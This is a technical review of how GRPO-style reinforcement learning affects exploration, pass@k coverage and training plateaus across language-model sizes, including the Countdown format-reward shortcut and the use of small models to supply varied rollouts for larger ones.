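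The same bias appeared in a small two-layer network choosing among 128 actions, so it does not require a language model. Two changes to training reduced the bias. The first cut the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, with the largest cut for the most probable proof. The second was to make two passes over each batch, so that common proofs reached GRPO's clipping limit and the second pass mainly affected rarer ones. With 32 attempts at each training theorem, the untrained model solved 7,707, standard GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with both changes solved 8,065. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model stopped the decline at many attempts but improved little on the original model. These experiments used a single language model and don't show whether small models have a stronger rank bias.

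### Narrowing that spreads between problems

Learning one problem can also reduce the model's chance of solving another. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured this in Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems. To a first approximation, an update on one response changes the log-probability of another by:

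learning rate × advantage × similarity of the two responses' gradients

Nguyen and colleagues collected solutions from the untrained model and tracked their probability during training. Single-attempt accuracy kept rising, but the correct solutions became less probable. After about 300 steps, pass@256 fell below that of the untrained model. Training improved performance on problems whose correct solutions were already probable and tended to reduce it on the others, a pattern the researchers call "winner-take-all".

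One case closely resembles the three-strategy example. The Qwen models could solve problems by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems at first, and training made it dominant, which raised reward on those problems. But code had been more accurate on Minerva, a test set of quantitative science problems, and performance dropped on the problems that the model used to solve with code.

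Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar effect on the training problems themselves. They compared a model being trained with GRPO to an untrained copy that made just as many attempts. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with training sets of 7,500 and 3,840 questions. The GRPO-trained model solved new questions faster at first, but the untrained copy eventually solved more questions at least once. The GRPO-trained model also produced fewer distinct answers, especially on questions it had not yet solved.

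An unsolved question gives GRPO no reward signal. If questions did not affect one another, the model would still answer the unsolved ones as the untrained copy did. The loss of variety on those questions must therefore have spread from questions that did produce updates. Song and colleagues then added a bonus for final answers that the model had rarely given. With this bonus, the model solved more training questions, but the added variety did not consistently improve test scores until the researchers also penalized answers that the model had given often.

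### What small models lose, and whether size matters

Wu and colleagues counted which problems models could solve before and after reinforcement learning, usually with thousands of attempts per problem. Because a softmax gives every response a nonzero probability, they counted a problem as solvable only if at least one attempt succeeded. After training, the 1.5B model in their study, ProRL, failed on 175 problems that its starting model had solved and solved 48 that the starting model had not. Its single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks still rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. A model can therefore lose rare solutions and still have a better policy overall, so a drop in pass@k alone does not show that training has settled on an inferior one.

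Some individual tasks come closer to showing that. On a set of power calculations, ProRL's starting model solved every question at least once in 32 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved 90% of them within eight attempts and no more in 1,024. On the remaining 10%, a normal-sized group of the trained model's attempts would almost certainly contain only failures, although the starting model had some chance of solving each one.

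In another run from the same 1.5B starting model, the number of olympiad problems lost rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5. Pass@256 fell from 88.0% before training to 79.7%. Average entropy per token does not always show this kind of narrowing. ProRL's rose from 0.44 to 0.52 as its wording became more varied, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

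At first sight, the counts suggest that smaller models lose more:

| Model after training | Size | Problems lost, out of those solved before | Problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1B | 104 of 865 (12.0%) | 83 |
| ProRL, second version | 1.5B | 175 of 2,563 (6.8%) | 48 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7B | 56 of 2,771 (2.0%) | 28 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7B | 86 of 2,771 (3.1%) | 26 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14B | 23 of 2,441 (0.9%) | 8 |
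| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14B | 23 of 2,497 (0.9%) | 16 |

These models differ in starting point and training recipe as well as size. The 14B models were tested on fewer benchmarks with fewer attempts, and OLMo 2 was tested only on mathematics problems, with just 256 attempts. Larger models also solve more problems reliably, so they have fewer borderline successes to lose. Some losses are due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts may not solve it when tested again. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain the small imbalances in OLMo 2 and Phi-4, but not ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains.

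Nguyen and colleagues conclude the opposite, that larger models tend to lose more coverage. Their comparison of Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5B and 7B is better controlled, since both models are from one family and had the same training data. With 256 to 1,024 attempts per problem, the 7B model lost more coverage than the 1.5B model on three of four benchmarks but gained coverage on the fourth. Averaged over all four, the drop was 4.5 percentage points at 1.5B and 3.9 at 7B. Llama 3.2 3B lost 7.3 points, mostly on one 30-problem competition. These figures show no clear effect of size.

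In at least one case, though with a 7B model, a different training method achieved better coverage from the same starting point. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on one dataset in two ways, by supervised learning from worked solutions and by reinforcement learning with DAPO. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% and the supervised model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the supervised model scored 66.9%, the DAPO model 55.2% and the untrained model 63.2%, so supervised training increased coverage on these problems and DAPO reduced it. The model's capacity can't explain that difference, because both runs started from the same model. The worked solutions can explain it, because they supplied successful reasoning that the model did not have to find for itself.

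## What small and large models try before training

How much a model can learn from final-answer rewards depends on how often it succeeds at the start. Pass@k tests run before reinforcement learning show how this success rate varies with model size.

### Pass@k across sizes

With enough attempts, even a very weak model solves some problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem from models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Gemma 2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia 160M went from 0.27% to 57% on problems from MATH. But none of the eight Pythia models, which go up to 12B, solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

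Brown and colleagues plotted these results against the logarithm of the number of attempts and found that models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. On this scale, a sideways shift means that the weaker model needs a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts to solve the same share of problems. Such curves never cross, so the stronger model leads at every k. For the same amount of computation, however, Llama 3 8B solved more problems than the 70B version on GSM8K, MATH and a set of formal proofs, although the 70B model nearly always did better on programming.

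Newer models also improve with size when k is small. *Soohak* (2026), a mathematics benchmark compiled by mathematicians, includes pass@3 scores for Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. On its Mini set, the scores rise from 35.75% at 0.6B to 46.30% at 1.7B, 60.68% at 8B and 70.80% at 32B. These are finished models, so the scores reflect both size and later training.

Base models give a cleaner comparison because they have had no such later training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured single-attempt accuracies on AIME 2024 of 10% for Qwen3 4B Base and 20% for Qwen3 8B Base. On AIME 2025, the two models scored 9.6% and 20.8%.

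### Where a small model overtakes a large one

Xu, Ren and colleagues report a different pattern in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*. They also tested Qwen3 base models on AIME 2024 and 2025. The 8B model was ahead of the 4B model with few attempts, but the 4B model overtook it at about 32 attempts and overtook the 14B model at about 200. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes a model's score for that year by 3.3 percentage points.

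The two models' curves can cross even when the small model is much worse at nearly everything. Suppose a large model solves 40% of problems on half its attempts and never solves the rest. A small model solves 15% of problems on half its attempts and another 45% on one attempt in 50.

| Attempts per problem | Large model: problems solved | Small model: problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% |
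| 8 | 40% | 22% |
| 32 | 40% | 36% |
| 64 | 40% | 48% |
| 256 | 40% | 60% |

With 256 attempts, the small model solves 50% more problems than the large one. But if training draws groups of eight attempts, only 22% of the small model's groups contain a success, compared with 40% of the large model's. The Qwen3 result has the same limitation. The 4B model took the lead at about 32 attempts, more than the 16 rollouts per problem used for DeepSeek-R1 but fewer than the 64 used for DeepSeekMath.

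Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, show exactly how the choice of k changes what the score measures. For any threshold τ, let G(τ) be the share of problems that the model solves with a success rate of at least τ. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of G(τ) over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weight:

k(1 − τ)^(k − 1)

About 8% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1% at k = 8, compared with about 92% at k = 256. Pass@256 therefore mostly measures how many problems a model can solve even rarely, and a group of eight rollouts seldom includes such rare successes.

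### Distinct answers, distinct errors and guesses

Xu and colleagues attribute the crossing to greater variety in small models. They drew 64 attempts per problem on AIME 2024 and calculated the share of final answers that were distinct:

| Qwen3 base model | Share of distinct answers | Distinct answers out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.576 | about 37 |
| 4B | 0.523 | about 33 |
| 8B | 0.492 | about 31 |
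| 14B | 0.476 | about 30 |

Two measures of variety in wording also fell as model size increased, but by less. An AIME problem has only one right answer, so about 36 of the 1.7B model's 37 distinct answers must be wrong. The number of distinct answers therefore mostly measures variety among errors.

Accuracy alone could also produce part of the trend. All of a model's right attempts at a problem share one answer, so a more accurate model gives fewer distinct answers even if its mistakes are just as varied. If the 8B model were five or six percentage points more accurate than the 4B model, that would explain the drop from 0.523 to 0.492. Zhang and colleagues measured a ten-point gap on the same problems, although they allowed longer responses. The 8B model's mistakes may therefore be as varied as the 4B model's.

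Some of the extra successes at large k may be lucky guesses. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on probability problems that had only 30 different answers among them. The model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but random draws from those 30 answers would almost certainly have done so too. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the right one 3% of the time in 32 attempts and 18% in 200.

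Large models can guess too, so guessing favours small models only to the extent that their guesses are more spread out. If guesses were scattered evenly over the thousand possible answers, 37 distinct guesses would include the right one 3.7% of the time, and 30 would include it 3.0% of the time. That difference is too small to explain much, but real guesses cluster around plausible values, so the true effect could be larger.

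Researchers have proposed two ways to reduce the influence of guessing. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32, which would remove most of the range where the 4B model leads. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines a stricter score, CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. In practice, another language model judges the reasoning, and this check is unreliable. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites an experiment in which leading models approved up to half of a set of solutions that had correct answers but invalid reasoning.

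It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for small models in general. Xu and colleagues attribute the small models' variety to distillation, noting that Qwen3 models of up to 14B learned to match a larger teacher's token probabilities in the final stages of training. In their view, fitting the teacher's behaviour into fewer parameters shifts the whole policy in a consistent direction. If this is right, small models trained without a teacher might not show the same variety. But the pass@k curves come from base checkpoints, which developers normally save before such late-stage training, so distillation may have had nothing to do with the result.

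### Varied attempts that are rarely right

A model's attempts can vary widely and still provide almost no training signal. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 responses from Qwen3 4B Base for each of 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The responses to each problem had 15.6 different openings on average, but the model solved only 30% of the problems at least once. Eight attempts cannot solve more problems on average than 16, so at least 70% of groups of eight would contain only failures. On the easier MATH-500, the same model solved 82% of the problems within eight attempts, so fewer than one group in five would contain only failures.

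Zhang and colleagues also found that reducing variety can increase successes. After GRPO training, the 4B model began almost every response with "Alright", so they made the untrained model start with that word and write the rest freely. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, and the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts rose from 30% to 35%. The GRPO-trained model used only 3.2 different openings per problem and solved 40% within 16 attempts.

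Training is most likely to lose the same successes that give small models their lead at large k, as the theorem-proving experiments of He and colleagues suggested. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found such losses in Qwen2.5 7B on "boundary" problems, which a model solves in less than 10% of attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256. A problem can qualify with a success rate as low as about 0.2%, and at that rate a group of eight attempts contains no success 98% of the time.

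In open-ended writing, too, more varied answers are not always better. In *NoveltyBench* (2025), the most varied answers came from two of the smallest models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that larger models gave fewer unique answers but better ones, and that Llama 8B and Qwen 14B did best on a measure combining the two. The smallest models can also seem varied because their text is incoherent. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that this often happened with Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B outside English, which made their answers look different from those of other models.

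Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, addressed this by counting only valid outputs. They asked models to write programs for loosely specified tasks, ran the programs on test inputs, and counted two programs as different only if their outputs differed. Programs that crashed did not count. By this measure, larger models were generally more varied, but models as small as about 500 million parameters often produced the most unique programs relative to their size. A small model can therefore be an efficient source of variety even if each of its attempts is less likely to be useful.

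### Small models as explorers for larger ones

Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, S2L-PO. At the start of training, a frozen small model generates all the rollouts. Its share falls steadily to zero over the first half of training, as rollouts from the large model replace them. GRPO computes advantages across the mixed group and updates only the large model. The second half is ordinary GRPO.

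The table gives single-attempt accuracy, in percent, after ordinary GRPO and after S2L-PO. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level problems. InternLM2.5 is another family of open models.

| Trained model | Small helper | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.7B | 15.0 → 23.8 | 12.1 → 22.5 | 57.3 → 61.5 | 18.1 → 19.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4B | 18.0 → 24.4 | 12.9 → 14.6 | 58.7 → 62.7 | 18.9 → 21.9 |
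| InternLM2.5 7B | 1.8B | 0.1 → 4.6 | 0.1 → 3.5 | 18.6 → 22.6 | 2.2 → 3.4 |

When the small model kept generating all the rollouts, the large model improved quickly, then levelled off and got worse. Switching gradually to the large model's own rollouts worked better than switching suddenly.

To test whether variety caused the gain, Xu and colleagues filtered out diverse rollouts from the 1.7B model until its diversity scores matched those of the 8B model. The 8B model then scored 14.7% on AIME 2024 and 12.0% on AIME 2025, almost the same as with ordinary GRPO. Mixing rollouts from two models therefore does not explain the gain on its own. But the filter may also have removed right answers, since these are unusual when a model mostly fails, and the paper does not report how many were lost. A better test would remove varied rollouts while keeping the number of right answers constant.

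There is some evidence that wrong attempts can help too. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) describes training a model on problems with partial solutions from weaker models. These partial solutions tended to be wrong or misleading, but training with them raised the model's entropy and pass@k. The benefit depended heavily on the training settings.

Xu and colleagues also argue mathematically that using a small model adds variety better than raising the sampling temperature does. If extra randomness gives a rollout at least a 1% chance of leaving its usual path at each token, fewer than 1% of rollouts are still on that path after 500 tokens. Later tokens then follow many unrelated beginnings, and their contributions to the update tend to cancel out. A small model differs from the large one in the same way at every token, so its rollouts can follow a coherent alternative.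 However, they assume in the proof that this difference affects the gradients at separate steps in similar directions, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the baseline was weak. The 8B model scored 15.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary GRPO, while Zhang and colleagues measured 20.0% for the same base model with no reinforcement learning. The difference may be due to response length, which Xu and colleagues limited to 4,096 tokens, half of Zhang and colleagues' limit. If so, some of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the limit. Even if the whole gain came from variety, the result shows only that a small model can help a larger one learn. It does not show whether the small model could have learned from its own varied attempts, because that model was frozen throughout.

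### Exploration in bandit problems

In a bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs and sees the payoff after each choice. To do well, the player has to try enough options to find a good one without wasting too many turns on bad ones. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models at 2B, 9B and 27B on this task. Each game offered 10 or 20 coloured buttons and lasted 50 turns. The prompt listed the model's earlier choices and their payoffs.

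With 10 buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger models tried 65%. When the models had to answer without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With 20 buttons, the larger models tried 45%. They mostly stopped trying new buttons after about 10 turns and kept pressing the best one they had found. When a response named no valid button, the program chose one at random, so invalid responses are unlikely to explain why the 2B model tried so few.

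The 2B model also copied choices that appeared often in its prompt. Schmied and colleagues wrote histories of past choices in which one button appeared up to 100 times, regardless of its reward. The 2B model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model, which instead favoured the button with the best reward so far. Larger models therefore copied less, but they still explored too little.

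A model may also identify the best choice without making it. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to use a standard strategy called upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to the average payoff of rarely tried buttons. The model correctly identified the best button 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. They did not test the smaller models this way, so it is unknown whether the gap between identifying the best button and choosing it depends on size.

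Reinforcement learning reduced these problems in the 2B model but did not remove them. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons it tried had risen by 12 percentage points. A bonus for trying new buttons raised the share further, from about 50% to 70%. Supervised training on games played by the UCB strategy brought the 2B model close to that strategy's performance, so the model had enough capacity for a much better policy than reinforcement learning had found. The reinforcement learning result resembles suboptimal convergence, but the share of buttons tried was still rising late in training, so the run may only have been slow.

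Later work shows that these results depend on how the options are worded. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on three-option bandits and scored their losses from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the options were named with random strings, Qwen3 32B scored 0.16, about the same as a standard bandit algorithm. When the worst option was named "Highest" and the best was named "Lowest", its score rose to 0.79. Models also explored more when payoffs were negative.

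*DORA Explorer* (2026) describes a bandit as a minimal "unit test" of exploration because the situation never changes and only the choice matters. But in a mathematics problem, the model has to construct a solution from thousands of tokens instead of picking from a short list, and it gets no reward until the end.

Exploration in GRPO also works differently from exploration in a bandit task. A bandit player sees the results of earlier choices and can decide to try something new. In GRPO, the model writes each rollout without seeing the others, so variety comes only from random sampling. The 2B model's narrow choices in bandits are therefore compatible with the wide variety of small models' answers on AIME. The bandit results are more relevant to agents, which act repeatedly and see the consequences within a single rollout. There, a small model's tendency to copy its earlier actions could keep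 it from finding a successful approach even when its first attempts are varied.

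## A shortcut that small models fall into on arithmetic puzzles

In the number puzzle Countdown, a model must combine a few whole numbers to reach a target, using each number once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For example, it can make 44 from 2, 4 and 26 as 2 × (26 − 4). Because a program can check any answer exactly and researchers can generate as many puzzles as they need, Countdown has become a common test for reinforcement learning on small models. It is also used to test alternatives such as evolution strategies, which vary the model's weights instead of sampling varied answers.

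*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses arithmetic puzzles to study which kinds of expression a model learns first. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers, normally drawing four rollouts per puzzle. A rollout received a reward of 0.1 for a properly formatted final expression and another 0.9 if the expression was right.

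Within about 25 updates, the 1.5B model's average reward rose to 0.1, which is what a model earns if it always gets the format right and never solves a puzzle. Its responses then became much shorter, because it had stopped reasoning and was writing only an expression, which was usually wrong. In some runs it later began to reason again and its reward climbed, but in others it kept earning only the format reward. The 3B model often took the same shortcut, but the 7B model did not.

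### Why the shortcut pays

Suppose a model can write a well-formatted guess, which always earns the 0.1 format reward, or give up that guarantee and reason at length, which earns 0.9 with probability p. The guess has the higher expected reward unless p exceeds 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The threshold falls to 0.10 when we count the format reward that a right answer also earns.

Before training, the models solved 2%, 5% and 10% of three-number puzzles, from the smallest model to the largest. Park and colleagues explain the 7B model's behaviour by arguing that a model gains nothing by settling for the smaller reward if it can already earn the larger one more than a tenth of the time. Only the 7B model was near that threshold.

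The calculation is too simple to explain the 7B model fully, because about 85% of the training puzzles had four numbers, and the 7B model solved only 2% of those. Its average over the training mix was therefore about 3%, well below the threshold. But reasoning does not always cost the format reward. If a share f of reasoned rollouts ends in a properly formatted answer, reasoning pays better when:

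accuracy with reasoning − accuracy of a bare guess > (1 − f)/9

The advantage needed falls from 11 percentage points for a model that never keeps the format to about two for one that keeps it 80% of the time. The 7B model may have avoided the shortcut because it could reason and still finish with a valid answer. The untrained models tended to write one guess after another until they ran out of tokens, which could lose them the format reward.

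The 1.5B model also lost very little reward at first by dropping its reasoning. Three numbers can form at most 108 essentially different expressions, so a random guess is right about 1% of the time, compared with 2% for the model's long responses. Guessing instead of reasoning lowers the expected reward by 0.009, while formatting answers reliably raises it by up to 0.1.

When all four rollouts in a group are well formatted but wrong, each earns 0.1 and the group produces no update. An occasional lucky guess does produce an update, but that update reinforces guessing. To escape, the model has to try reasoning again and succeed, after training has made reasoning rare. Its situation is much like that of the model in the three-strategy example that initially uses the sound method 1% of the time.

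GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can add to the difficulty. Without the division, a right answer among three formatted failures gets an advantage of +0.675, and an unformatted answer among three formatted failures gets −0.075. With the division, the advantages are +1.73 and −1.73, so a formatting error counts as much as a solved puzzle. Park and colleagues left the division out of their main runs. When they put it back, the 1.5B model's responses grew longer, its reward stalled for a time, and its final average accuracy was 60% instead of 85%. The 3B model did about equally well either way.

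To find out why the responses grew, they trained one model only on positive advantages and another only on negative ones. Only the second model's responses grew longer. Their explanation is that lowering the probability of every token in a failed response also lowers the probability of the token that ends it, so the model keeps writing after giving its answer.

### What lets a run escape

Park and colleagues found that larger groups at the start of training could get the small models out. They drew 16 rollouts per puzzle for the 1.5B model and 8 for the 3B model, then returned to four once the model had started reasoning again. These sizes fit the scarcity explanation surprisingly well. The table gives the chance that a group contains at least one right answer to a three-number puzzle, assuming that every puzzle has the untrained model's average success rate:

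| Model | Success rate before training | Groups of 4 | Larger starting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 2% | 8% | 28% (groups of 16) |
| 3B | 5% | 19% | 34% (groups of 8) |
| 7B | 10% | 34% | not needed |

The larger groups brought both small models close to the 34% that the 7B model had with groups of four. Because the number of puzzles per update stayed the same, the larger groups also gave the 1.5B model four times as many rollouts per update, and so about four times as many successes.

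Large groups helped the model escape the shortcut but did not help after that. When Park and colleagues kept groups of 16 for the 1.5B model to the end, its reward began to fall about halfway through the planned training, and its average accuracy was 78%. A run with groups of four throughout reached 85%. The 1.5B model in that run also got past the shortcut without help, so escape depends partly on chance.

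The choice of puzzles mattered as well, and here the results are harder to square with scarcity. Park and colleagues sorted the puzzles into 114 patterns according to the form of the solution. The hardest patterns have the form A − (…) or A ÷ (…), with three numbers inside the brackets, as in A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). A model writing from left to right has to commit to the first number and the operator before it has worked out the rest. They trained the 1.5B model three times on each of six selections of puzzles, starting with groups of 16 every time:

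| Training puzzles | Runs that escaped, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Three numbers only | 0 |
| Four numbers only | 3 |
| All except the hardest patterns | 0 |
| Random 30% of patterns | 1 |
| Random 40% of patterns | 2 |
| Random 50% of patterns | 3 |

Every run on three-number puzzles failed and every run on four-number puzzles escaped the shortcut, even though the untrained model solved 2% of the three-number puzzles and almost none of the four-number ones. If only the frequency of successes mattered, the three-number puzzles should have worked best. Park and colleagues suggest that the easier selections lack varied rollouts that earn a high reward. Another possible explanation is that guessing works too well on easy puzzles. Four numbers can form up to 2,304 expressions, so a guess almost never succeeds and reasoning has a clearer advantage. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and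 there were only three runs per selection. Even if each run had a 50% chance of escaping, all three would fail one time in eight.

The 1.5B model kept using the shortcut when trained with PPO instead of GRPO, even though PPO's critic allows finer credit assignment. This is slight evidence against poor credit assignment as the cause, but Park and colleagues ran PPO with only one seed, and a critic has little to learn from when nearly every reward is 0.1. The 3B and 7B models improved faster per update with PPO than with GRPO, but their entropy also fell faster. The 3B model's pass@32 ended at 90% with PPO, compared with 95% with GRPO.

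Size alone does not determine which models take the shortcut. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B all fell into it. The 8B model escaped unaided with groups of four. The two smaller models did not, but with groups of 16 and 8 each escaped in two of three runs.

Even after escaping the shortcut, the Llama models did not learn to reason usefully. They generally guessed one expression and padded it with repeated answers or gibberish. When Park and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B about 50 updates of supervised training before reinforcement learning, it then learned much as the Qwen models did. They intended the supervised training to teach the format, but its examples also showed failed attempts followed by a correct one. The model may therefore have learned to try several expressions and check each one, which is a large part of solving the puzzle.

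### The small models had enough capacity

The small Qwen models that escaped nearly caught up with the large one. The table gives their scores on four-number puzzles that they had not trained on:

| Model | Pass@32 before training | Pass@32 after training | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0% | 93% | 82% |
| 3B | 20% | 94% | 81% |
| 7B | 36% | 98% | 86% |

The comparison slightly favours the 7B model. Its reward began to fall before training ended, so Park and colleagues used its best checkpoints. By the end, its pass@32 had dropped to 92%.

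A 1.5B model stuck in the shortcut therefore has a far worse policy than the same model can represent. This is stronger evidence of suboptimal convergence than a comparison with a distilled model, because the better policy came from the same starting weights, reward and algorithm. The shortcut may still be a plateau rather than a true local optimum, since some runs with groups of four left it and others might also have left with more time.

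Once the 1.5B model had started to reason, outcome rewards were enough to give it a better policy on this task than supervised training did. When Park and colleagues trained the model on correct expressions without any reasoning, it reached a pass@32 of 82% on four-number puzzles. It reached only 25% when the training examples included randomly generated failed attempts before the correct expression.

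Size still made some difference on the hardest puzzles. When the models used a pattern of the form A ÷ (…) with three numbers in the brackets, they were right 61% of the time at 1.5B, 76% at 3B and 80% at 7B. On five-number puzzles, which no model had trained on, average accuracy was 36%, 39% and 46%.

These scores come only from successful training runs. Park and colleagues trained each model with three seeds and discarded unstable runs, which left two runs at 1.5B, two at 3B and all three at 7B. Including the discarded runs in the average would show a larger gap between sizes, but that gap would reflect how reliably the models train rather than how much they can represent.

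This trap also depends on the format reward. Without that reward, a model would gain nothing by writing well-formatted wrong answers. But the 1.5B model would then get no signal from about 92% of its groups of four on three-number puzzles and from nearly all of its groups on four-number puzzles, so its accuracy might have stayed near zero.

### Lost reasoning without a format reward

A model can stop reasoning for other reasons too. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, also trained Qwen2.5 3B on Countdown and found that some checkpoints wrote only an equation, with no reasoning. Asked to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229, one of these immediately wrote an expression that comes to 504. When they instructed a model that had stopped reasoning to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles, while a model that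 had kept reasoning during training solved 98. Their main Countdown experiments gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the runs that lost their reasoning used the same reward, this failure can happen without a format bonus.

Those main experiments also give a second example of a small model settling on an inferior policy. On a harder set of four-number puzzles, the 3B model solved 19.1% with one attempt after ordinary GRPO. With 128 attempts it solved only 24.0%, so it succeeded and failed on much the same puzzles each time. Gai and colleagues then changed the reward. They interrupted each rollout at several points, asked the model for its answer, and favoured rollouts in which the right answer emerged gradually over those in which the model had it from the start. With this reward, the same 3B model solved 61.1% with one attempt and 81.2% with 128, so lack of capacity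 cannot explain the earlier result.

However, larger models can settle on an answer early more often than small ones. Gai and colleagues found this in Qwen3 base models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B on chemistry questions, before any reinforcement learning. The trend may not carry over to Countdown, where a model has to search, because larger models may more often know the answer to a science question without working it out.

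### Half-billion-parameter models

Park and colleagues built on earlier work that made Countdown popular for this kind of training. In January 2025, Pan, Zhang and colleagues released *TinyZero*, code that reproduced DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a small scale for less than $30. They reported that Qwen2.5 models of 3B and above learned to search for solutions and check their own work, while the 0.5B base model did not learn to reason. This was an early and influential sign that the training requires a minimum model size. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) traces the 0.1 reward for well-formatted wrong answers to *TinyZero*, so the 0.5B model may have fallen into the format shortcut. The project's instructions mention the failure but don't describe what the model did.

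Later work shows that a 0.5B model can improve on Countdown if it starts from a better policy. In *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, a 2026 Stanford student project, Gupta first gave Qwen2.5 0.5B supervised training on worked examples of search. He then trained it for 100 updates with RLOO, an algorithm much like GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group. Each group had eight rollouts. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong one and 0 for no readable answer.

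The project tested the idea that training stalls because groups stop producing a signal. The share of zero-advantage groups stayed at about 28% throughout, but what those groups contained changed completely. At the start, nearly all of them consisted of well-formatted wrong answers. By the end, most consisted of right answers, on puzzles that the model had mastered. The shares of individual rollouts changed as follows:

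| Result of a rollout | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 23% | 54% |
| Well-formatted wrong answer | 74% | 20% |
| No readable answer | 2% | 26% |

This model moved away from relying on the format reward, as the incentive calculation predicts. It was already right 23% of the time, about twice the threshold, and it could reason while keeping the format.

A growing share of rollouts gave no answer, nearly always because the search reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. *What Broke & Why* describes a more extreme case, in which every Countdown rollout hit the length limit and the reward stayed flat. Allowing longer responses fixed that run, and its reward climbed to 2.96 out of about 3. But when Gupta doubled the limit for testing the 0.5B model, single-attempt accuracy fell from 56% to 48%. The model had trained with the shorter limit, so this does not show what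 training with a longer one would have done. *Learning When to Think* (2026) reports something similar for a distilled 1.5B model. Its correct Countdown solutions took about 300 tokens, and allowing more tokens did not help it solve the remaining puzzles.

Gupta also tried penalizing missing answers, raising the sampling temperature, starting with easier puzzles and fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers. None of these improved single-attempt accuracy, though each had only one run. The penalty reduced the share of missing answers from 26% to 14%, but the model mostly gave wrong answers in their place.

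Eleven of the 50 test puzzles remained unsolved after 320 attempts each, spread over five versions of the trained model. All eleven require multiplication or division. In one, the goal was to make 44 from 2, 4 and 26, and none of the model's 89 readable answers tried either operation. Gupta interprets this as a limit on the model's ability to combine multiplication and division with other steps.

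The training puzzles offer another explanation, because they came from the older kind of Countdown collection, which rarely requires multiplication or division. In 10,000 puzzles from the *TinyZero* collection, Park and colleagues found no examples of 18 of their 114 patterns. The unsolved four-number puzzles also had only 8 valid solutions on average, compared with 111 for those the model solved reliably, so sampling was much less likely to find one. The 1.5B model learned most multiplication and division patterns when it trained on a balanced collection for about 1,600 updates instead of 100. Training the 0.5B model on the same balanced puzzles for as long would help show whether it lacks the capacity to learn these patterns or has seen too few successful attempts that use them.

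## Learning speed and final scores across model sizes

The gap between model sizes is much wider on a broad collection of mathematics problems than on Countdown, where small models that escaped the format shortcut nearly caught up with a larger one. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, on about 50,000 problems with a 0/1 reward. They trained each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 held-out problems from the same collection. The base models' final single-attempt accuracy rose with each increase in size, from 7.0% at 0.5B to 60.7% at 72B.

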